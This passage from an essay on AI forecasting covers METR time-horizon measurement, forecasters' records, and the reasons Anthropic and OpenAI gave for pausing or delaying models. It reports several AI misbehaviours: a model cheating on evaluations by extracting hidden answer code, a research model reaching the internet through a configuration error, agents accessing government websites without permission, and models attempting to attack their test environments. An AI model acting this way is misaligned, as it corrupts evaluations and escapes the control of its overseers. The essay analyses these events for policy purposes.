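The slowest rate leads to tasks that take half a working week, and the fastest to tasks that take more than two weeks. Some of the recent speed also came from a change in the test. METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89 after it added, removed and revised tasks. The revision steepened the trend by cutting the horizon of one version of GPT-4 by 57% and raising GPT-5's by 55%. The estimated annual growth rose from about 10-fold to 17-fold, although the estimate still covered nearly the same models. METR considers the new set of tasks better, but anyone who had planned with the old rate would have had to revise the plan without any news about AI.

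Two months later, METR (2026) described a mistake it had just corrected in its calculations. METR assumes that a model's success rate on a task depends on the task's length:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^β)

Here *t* is how long the task takes a person, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, and *β* determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With *β* = 1, a model with a four-hour horizon would succeed on 80% of one-hour tasks. METR's software included a penalty that made the fitted curves too shallow. For the strongest models, a shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, so the penalty inflated their horizons. The correction lowered recent values by up to 20%, which is only about a month of progress at a doubling time of 89 days.

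Other weaknesses matter more. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, had an estimated horizon of 12 hours after the correction. If it had never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes, this better performance would have lowered the estimate to 9 hours, because the fitted curve could then have been steeper. Without the tasks METR has made public, the estimate would have been 7 hours and 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained the model on those tasks, and METR thought the difference mainly showed how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

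METR has few tasks long enough to test the best models. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the January version take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the rest. When METR compared such estimates with measured times, about 80% were within a factor of four. The longest estimates are more likely to be too high, which would make the best models look better than they are. METR roughly estimates that correcting for this could reduce those models' horizons by about 30%, but it couldn't rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

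METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 was 5 to 66 hours. METR's chart showed the interval, but the single number was repeated more widely. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) reports that METR's David Rein stressed how noisy the measurement was. Lee concluded that nobody could yet tell whether the apparent acceleration was real or a statistical artifact. In January, one of the measure's main authors had already warned, in notes on its limitations on METR's website, that many readers overstated its precision (METR, 2026).

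Even an exact time horizon would be easy to misread. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes in the first version of METR's measurements. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A manager who gave it a two-hour job therefore couldn't count on a second attempt to succeed if the first one failed. METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Witkin considers them so unrealistic that the chart is almost no help in judging whether AI will replace office workers. The chart is still evidence that models are improving, since they improved on the same tasks, but Witkin's criticism is a good reason not to convert hours on the chart into jobs.

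### When the model cheats

In May 2026, METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the model's measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and counted cheating. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

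The rule for scoring cheating can change a model's estimated time horizon. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at eight-hour tasks and passes 60, but cheats in 20 of those 60. If the testers count cheating as success, the model passes 60%, and its 50% horizon is probably longer than eight hours. If they count it as failure, the model passes 40%, and its horizon is probably shorter. If they discard the attempts with cheating, it passes 40 of the remaining 80, or 50%, which puts the horizon at about eight hours. Counting cheating as success may credit the model with skills it doesn't have, while counting it as failure may underrate a model that could have solved the tasks honestly.

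METR has since put more weight on other evidence. In September, METR (2026) spent ten business days testing Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, including a restricted version of a competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. It aimed to assess directly whether AI had dramatically accelerated Anthropic's research or would now do so. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. Users of the chart therefore have good reason to believe progress has continued, but they have no dependable doubling time for the second half of 2026.

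### Experts who expected less

Forecasts based on judgment don't need a working benchmark, but AI has often progressed faster than they predicted too. In 2024 Epoch AI interviewed three Fields Medal-winning mathematicians and an expert on the International Mathematical Olympiad about the FrontierMath benchmark, and reported that they expected AI to need several years to solve its hardest problems. Epoch AI later added a tier of even harder problems. In September 2026, less than two years after the benchmark's launch, QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems from that tier. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning too easy to separate the best models.

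OpenAI's access to many of the solutions can't explain that result, because a score of 97.6% leaves only about one problem unsolved. The model must also have solved nearly all the problems whose answers Epoch AI had withheld. In its extrapolation for Google DeepMind, Epoch AI projected that AI could solve FrontierMath as early as 2027, which was more accurate than the mathematicians' forecasts but still slightly too late.

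Ajeya Cotra had more data and also guessed too low. In January 2026 she forecast the longest time horizon of any AI model at the end of the year. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but she raised her median to 24 hours in case progress had sped up. Her 20th percentile was 15 hours and her 80th was 40. Seven weeks later, after METR estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours, she called her forecast much too conservative and guessed the true figure would pass 100 hours by the end of the year (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

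She may never find out how wrong she was, because her original median and her new guess are both above 16 hours, the most that METR can measure reliably. Forecasters who want their forecasts scored have to choose a measure that will still be reliable when the forecasts come due.

Forecasts of how much AI would speed up research at AI companies were also too low, if METR's November report on Anthropic is right. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, compared with METR's main estimate of 1.9. Mowshowitz says METR's own team hadn't expected substantial acceleration either.

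These examples may make forecasters look more timid than they are, because underestimates come to light sooner than overestimates. Cotra could tell in March that a forecast for December was too low, but a forecast of AGI in 2030 can't be proved too optimistic until 2030 is over. A fair record would include every forecast whose date has passed, not only those that proved too low.

*AI 2027* is the best-known forecast that proved too fast. The AI Futures Project graded its own scenario against events and found that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate it later raised to about 75%. If either rate held, an event the scenario placed in December 2027, 32 months after publication, would happen between late 2028 and spring 2029. A delay of about a year hardly matters to a government deciding whether to prepare at all, but it matters a great deal to a company that has moved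 its spending forward to meet the earlier date.

Other readers have graded the same scenario differently. Mowshowitz thinks the speedup METR found at Anthropic puts events several months ahead of *AI 2027*. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks the scenario greatly overstates what AI can do in real research, based on data about how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. From June to October, the length of the tasks that AI could handle inside OpenAI at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly than either *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's chart would have predicted.

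Naam used little or no data from Anthropic, and METR's report covered only Anthropic, so both could be right about the companies they examined. Mowshowitz also compared rates of progress, while Naam compared the lengths of real tasks. Those measures can give different results, because AI could speed up research a good deal by doing many short tasks well. Grades like these are useful only to planners who know which measure their plan depends on.

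### Probabilities that nobody can score

Estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction cannot be checked against later events the way the forecasts discussed so far can. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable*, argue that governments should not base policy on such estimates. They write that a state must give people reasons for restricting what they may do, and that a number is not a reason unless the forecaster can explain where it came from.

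An estimate of the risk of extinction from AI could be based on past cases, a theory or personal judgment. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, but there are no past cases of extinction by AI and nothing similar enough to use instead. Astronomers can calculate the risk from asteroids because they understand the physics and have observed thousands of small impacts, but nobody has a comparable theory of how AI and its regulation will develop. That leaves personal judgment, on which forecasters disagree widely. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI experts and superforecasters spent months trying to persuade one another. Their median estimates for extinction from AI by 2100 were still 3% among the experts and 0.38% among the superforecasters, and the middle half of the experts ranged from 0.25% to 12%.

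Narayanan and Kapoor show that a forecaster's record on other questions is very little evidence of how well they forecast rare events. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a forecast below 1%. That forecaster would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Yet it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure of detecting the difference in their scores under one common scoring rule, and a trillion under another.

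This is a convincing argument against using a figure such as 3% in a cost-benefit calculation, but a less convincing one for any particular policy. Narayanan and Kapoor also claim that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk. One of their readers objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would raise it. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asked whether those policies shouldn't also help if the risk is high.

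Defenders of forecasting can add that an official who calls a risk "negligible" instead of giving a number has still made an estimate, and that some people may take the word to mean one in a hundred and others one in a million. Numbers also show how opinion shifts with the news. On Metaculus, the probability that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on February 11, 2022, two weeks before the invasion. But that question had a deadline and a clear answer, so it is better evidence for forecasting wars than for forecasting extinction.

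Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, suggests that experts keep giving numbers but divide their view into certainty that a catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. An expert who says 25% might be 25% certain that it will and 75% certain that it won't. Another might be 0.1% certain that it will, 0.3% certain that it won't, and otherwise ignorant. That expert could also say 25%, because 0.1 is a quarter of the combined 0.4. The first expert has told a policymaker a lot about the risk, while the second has mostly reported a lack of evidence. Lohn's method would stop an official from treating the two answers as agreement, though it doesn't make either of them right.

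The argument does not apply to most of the forecasts that companies and think tanks use. Legal thresholds, testing intervals and Google DeepMind's safety plan rely on growth rates or dates, not on a probability of extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI milestones, which recur often enough to give forecasters a meaningful track record, and think that even risk forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers. But they warn about how milestones are defined. Metaculus gave a 96% chance that AI would match human intelligence before 2040, but the question measured intelligence by exam results in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast but thought it meant little for policy.

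### What a wrong growth rate costs a planner

Suppose Alder, the invented AI company from earlier, wants better security in place before any model can complete tasks that take a person a month, or 160 working hours. The upgrade takes six months. In February 2026 the best model has a time horizon of 12 hours, so the horizon has to double about 3.7 times to reach 160 hours.

If the time horizon doubles every 196 days, it will reach 160 hours in February 2028, and Alder can start work in August 2027. If it doubles every 89 days, it will reach that length in January 2027, and Alder has to start in July 2026. If Alder plans for the slow rate and the fast one is correct, it will start seven months after the models arrive and finish 13 months late. The opposite mistake means paying for the upgrade about a year early, which may be expensive but leaves nothing unprotected.

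Alder could plan for the whole range instead. It would start the cheap or slow parts straight away, such as hiring and ordering equipment, and put off the expensive parts until it knew more. It could also add a review clause requiring staff to re-estimate the growth rate every three months. By the first review, in May 2026, the horizon would be about 16 hours at the slow rate and 24 at the fast rate. If the measured horizon were close to 24 hours, Alder would know in time to start in July.

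The clause works only if Alder can tell 16 hours from 24, which METR's tests could not do reliably in May 2026. Alder would need a second indicator, such as how much work its engineers now give to AI, or a rule to start the upgrade whenever the measurements can no longer rule out the faster rate.

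## What triggered actual company decisions

Companies seldom say publicly in advance what evidence would make them act, but they usually give a reason when they pause training, hold back a model or rewrite their rules. The table lists nine such decisions by Anthropic and OpenAI since May 2025, and its last column shows whether the company named a forecast, a test result, an incident or competition.

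| Date | Decision | Reason given | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic turned on stricter safeguards against weapons misuse | It could no longer make a good case that the risk was low | Test result |
| February 2026 | Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause without adequate safeguards | Unclear thresholds, little regulation, and safeguards that one company might not achieve alone | Competition |
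| April 2026 | Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners | The model's hacking abilities | Test result |
| July 2026 | OpenAI disclosed a pause in staff access to a long-running model | New kinds of failure that its tests had missed | Incident |
| August 7, 2026 | OpenAI paused work on its Astra model wherever security fell short of a new standard | Astra might have reached the highest danger level for hacking | Test result |
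| August 18, 2026 | OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in some training and kept its largest planned run on hold | The attack on Hugging Face, Astra's test results and rapid internal progress | Incident and test result |
| September 20, 2026 | OpenAI paused training of its most capable models | A research model had gained limited internet access | Incident |
| September 28, 2026 | OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra | The model "didn't quite meet the bar" | Test result |
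| November 30, 2026 | Anthropic announced a delay of at least six weeks in training its next model | Higher standards for safety and security | None of these |

The companies named test results in five cases, incidents in three and competition in one. Neither company officially gave a forecast as its reason; the closest was OpenAI's mention of rapid internal progress. These counts are only a rough guide because the table leaves out models released on schedule and pauses that a company considered but rejected.

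### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge

In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next danger level. When it removed the promise, Anthropic (2026) explained that its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but even an extensive laboratory trial hadn't shown that the risk was high. It also said that governments had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety, and that a single company might find the strictest safeguards impossible, citing a RAND report that called the highest standard of protection against theft "currently not possible".

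Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a blunter version from an executive, who told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

Holden Karnofsky, who once helped run Open Philanthropy, led the rewrite of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. His personal account, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), adds a forecast to the official reasons for the change. Anthropic's leadership saw a reasonable probability that within two years its models would cross the thresholds for much stricter safeguards. Most people took those safeguards to include protecting the models from state-backed hackers. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to do that in two years without pausing, potentially for years, or slowing down about as much.

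His argument depends on that forecast. If the thresholds had seemed ten years away, Anthropic would have had time to improve its security or wait for regulation, and the pledge would have been little burden in the meantime. When Karnofsky helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023, he thought some safeguards that looked unachievable might turn out to be achievable, partly because nobody knew when powerful AI would arrive. In the clearest case of a forecast influencing a company's decision, the expectation of faster progress helped loosen a safety commitment.

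The forecast may not have been decisive. Karnofsky says the revision was mainly meant to fix design flaws, and he had been pushing for it since February 2025. He doesn't explain how the leadership arrived at two years. Anthropic published the new policy on February 24, the same day it first gave staff access to an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. The leadership may therefore have relied partly on a model that no outside forecaster had seen.

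Karnofsky also says he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that Anthropic's models lacked the relevant abilities, because the old policy would have required the company to pause or slow down if it declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds. He doesn't think the company made any unreasonable calls. In April, Anthropic judged Claude Mythos Preview to be below the threshold for automated research. By then, the opposite finding would no longer have required a pause. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that it would have committed the company to pursue the relevant goals in its safety roadmap.

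People disagree about whether Anthropic's pledge was ever firm. Williams and Freund of GovAI had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, and they point to an escape clause that let it lower its safeguards if competitors didn't match them. If they were right, dropping the pledge changed Anthropic's stated policy more than its likely behaviour. But a commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* said that Anthropic employees had described the policy as binding more than a dozen times.

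Karnofsky himself predicted that no leading AI company would slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy. OpenAI's actions tested that prediction less than six months later.

### OpenAI's pauses in August and September

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on August 7 that its model Astra might have reached the "Critical" level for hacking in the company's safety framework. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and on tests run over the previous few days. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements.

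The framework required OpenAI to slow development until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios thought this could be the first time a leading AI company had committed to slowing one of its own models over hacking concerns. By September 1, OpenAI considered Astra safe enough to release, so whether the slowdown refutes Karnofsky depends on what counts as significant.

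The larger pause is harder to explain, because OpenAI gave several reasons for it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) names the July attack on Hugging Face, the preliminary finding about Astra and rapid progress in the company's research. *Path to Astra* (2026), published two weeks later, mentions only the attack when explaining why certain training had stopped for two weeks. The company resumed its largest planned run on August 28, after putting new security requirements in place.

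OpenAI told reporters that its August measures were not simply a reaction to the attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Its chief scientist, Jakob Pachocki, talked about preparing for similar developments outside the company. But an unnamed source in Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) said the attack had started a broader shift in how AI labs thought about scaling safely.

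Immediately after the attack, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters on jobs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. This was weeks before the finding about Astra, so the finding can't explain the restriction. The attack and the finding both came before the August 18 announcement, and either might have been enough to cause the two-week pause.

In September, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days, again citing an incident. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that a research model had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from their restricted environments, and the agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them reach the internet. The company fixed the flaws and resumed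 training on October 1, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

OpenAI decided to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra while that pause was still in force. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that researchers had raised concerns. The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and the company had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI attributed the delay to its standards, but it had probably raised them because of the summer's incidents.

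### Anthropic's delay in November

Anthropic's latest decision is the hardest to attribute to an incident. On November 30, Dario Amodei announced that the company had postponed pre-training of its next model from November to January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei said neither a safety or security incident nor any credible concern that one had occurred had prompted the delay. Anthropic wanted to improve its alignment work and better protect its models from theft. It was moving more than 100 additional employees to such projects and had found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

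Anthropic's six-week delay for its latest frontier model applies to training, though some reports described it as a pause in releases. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Amodei could extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with progress by January.

Like Alder's board minutes, Anthropic's announcement gives both the old plan and the new one. Anthropic attributed the change to a higher standard, which a company would mostly adopt if it expected more capable models. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company also introduced a 14-day wait before new models can help with research on their successors, to prevent runaway self-improvement. That danger is still mostly in the future, so the rule is based on an expectation about where AI research is heading.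 But Amodei did not say that a particular forecast had changed the date. METR had published its estimate of Anthropic's acceleration 25 days earlier, so a connection is possible but not established.

The delay is some evidence against the view that competition decides everything. Amodei pointed out that the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up about half of Anthropic's lead over a rival three months behind, and about an eighth of its lead over a Chinese rival a year behind.

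Anthropic may also have had something to gain from the delay. It had gone public 11 days earlier, and Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that its shares rose on the news and that it faced growing criticism from the AI safety community. If the delay pleased both investors and critics, it was less of a sacrifice than it seems, although Anthropic couldn't have been sure how investors would react.

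### What insiders say about forecasting

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher, and his work included forecasting AI progress. His own timelines became much shorter. He told the New York Times in 2024 that he had urged Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to put more effort into safety, and that Altman had said he agreed but little had changed. Kokotajlo resigned in April 2024, saying he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly as it approached AGI. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and believed in its scientific approach to risk.

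His account is good evidence that OpenAI had someone working on forecasts and that a warning reached its leaders. It is weaker evidence that the warning had no effect, because one employee doesn't see every discussion. OpenAI published its first safety framework in December 2023, while he still worked there, but there is no public evidence of whether his forecasts contributed to it.

Karnofsky views Anthropic's rules more favourably. He believes they made its models much harder to "jailbreak", or trick into ignoring their restrictions. The work needed researchers to build filters for dangerous requests, engineers to run them cheaply and other staff to deal with customers whose harmless requests had been blocked. Many of these people had other priorities, but a public goal with the leadership's support gave them a reason to cooperate.

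This is one of the few direct insider claims about what a company would have done without its safety rules. Karnofsky has reasons to be generous because he helped develop the idea behind the policy and works for Anthropic. One LessWrong commenter also pointed out that his family stood to gain from its stock market listing. But he also reports failures. He isn't sure the protection against jailbreaks was worth the effort, and he thinks the focus on preventing model theft may have distracted from more ordinary security. When the company turned to the next level of safeguards, the urgency disappeared because the goals seemed out of reach.

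The two accounts are compatible. Altman could agree with Kokotajlo's warning and then set it aside, while Anthropic had turned its worries about future models into a public rule that many departments had to follow.

### Do forecasts act before the incident?

Companies may rarely act because of forecasts, and mostly act after something has gone wrong or in response to competitors. If so, preparations made years earlier would matter little. Alternatively, forecasts may influence decisions indirectly, by leading companies to set thresholds, build tests and hire teams before any incident. Companies could then act on a test result before anyone is harmed, and their decisions would refer to rules that already existed.

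OpenAI's pauses in July and September fit the first reading. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that in July the company had to write new tests because its existing ones had missed the failures. Before the Hugging Face attack, the company did not monitor every training run and test in which models used tools. It extended its monitoring afterwards, and the added monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored.

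The attack also showed a limit of early preparation. Based on later testing, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its released products would have prevented the attack, but it hadn't applied them to the internal test in which the attack began.

Anthropic's safeguards of May 2025 and OpenAI's August 7 decision fit the second reading better. In both cases, the company followed a rule from 2023 for handling a dangerous ability, and acted on uncertain test results without waiting for proof of danger. OpenAI stresses that it wrote its framework well before its models approached these levels of ability. Anthropic describes its own policy as an answer to risks that didn't yet exist but could emerge quickly from "an exponentially advancing technology". The companies therefore adopted their policies partly because they expected fast progress. Still, they needed only a general belief that AI would improve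 quickly, which a twofold or a tenfold annual growth rate would have supported equally well.

Anthropic restricted the release of Claude Mythos Preview based on its own tests, before any publicly known harm. This looks like successful preparation, but the company's safety policy didn't require the restriction. Williams and Freund note that the February revision had removed the policy's references to cyber operations. Both Anthropic and OpenAI held back a model over its hacking abilities, though only OpenAI had a formal threshold for them, so a company may need skilled testers more than a written threshold.

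Anthropic also describes a smaller decision in the system card for that model. Early signs in training suggested that the model would be very capable, so for the first time the company spent 24 hours checking its behaviour before giving it to staff widely. Here a prediction did change what a company did, but it was a short-term prediction based on the model's own training, and it delayed wider staff access by only a day.

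For several decisions, the public record doesn't show whether the company acted on foresight or in response to an incident. A test result may look like evidence of foresight even when the company designed the test after an incident. OpenAI, for example, turned the hardest tasks from the evaluation behind the Hugging Face attack into a test of whether models would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing the work. Its older model GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI has not said whether GPT-6.1 Astra failed a test of this kind. If it did, the July incident helped stop an autumn release, although the stated reason was the model's behaviour.

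### What companies leave out

Companies choose which reasons to publish, and a true reason can still be incomplete. A company might cite "higher standards" rather than fear of another attack, or a safety concern rather than a product that wasn't ready, because it sounds better. Readers can also infer a cause from the order in which a report mentions events. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI's September pause came after the company disclosed that its agents had accessed government websites without permission, while OpenAI's later statement linked the pause to the research model that got onto the internet.

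Former employees can fill some gaps, but those who leave over a disagreement are more likely to speak. Current employees have jobs and shares to protect. Miles Brundage, who had led OpenAI's work on preparing for AGI, left in October 2024 partly because he found the company's limits on what he could publish too strict.

Decisions not to act are even harder to find. OpenAI never explained why it didn't follow its forecasters' advice to delay GPT-4 further. An exception came in August 2026, when Anthropic argued that it didn't need to pause its most capable models as long as its safeguards held. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that Anthropic cited a 186-page risk report. Only weeks earlier, Anthropic had disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations, so it and OpenAI drew different conclusions from broadly similar incidents.

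The most useful effect of a forecast could be to prevent an incident. If Anthropic's filters stopped someone from getting help with a weapon, the company might see a blocked request but wouldn't know whether the person would have succeeded. The record therefore understates the case for the second reading, because prevented incidents usually don't make the news.

Anthropic's new policy may provide better evidence, because it requires a risk report every three to six months that shows outsiders some of the company's reasoning for going ahead with its models instead of pausing. But Anthropic writes the reports itself, can redact them, and has to submit them to outside review only under narrow conditions.
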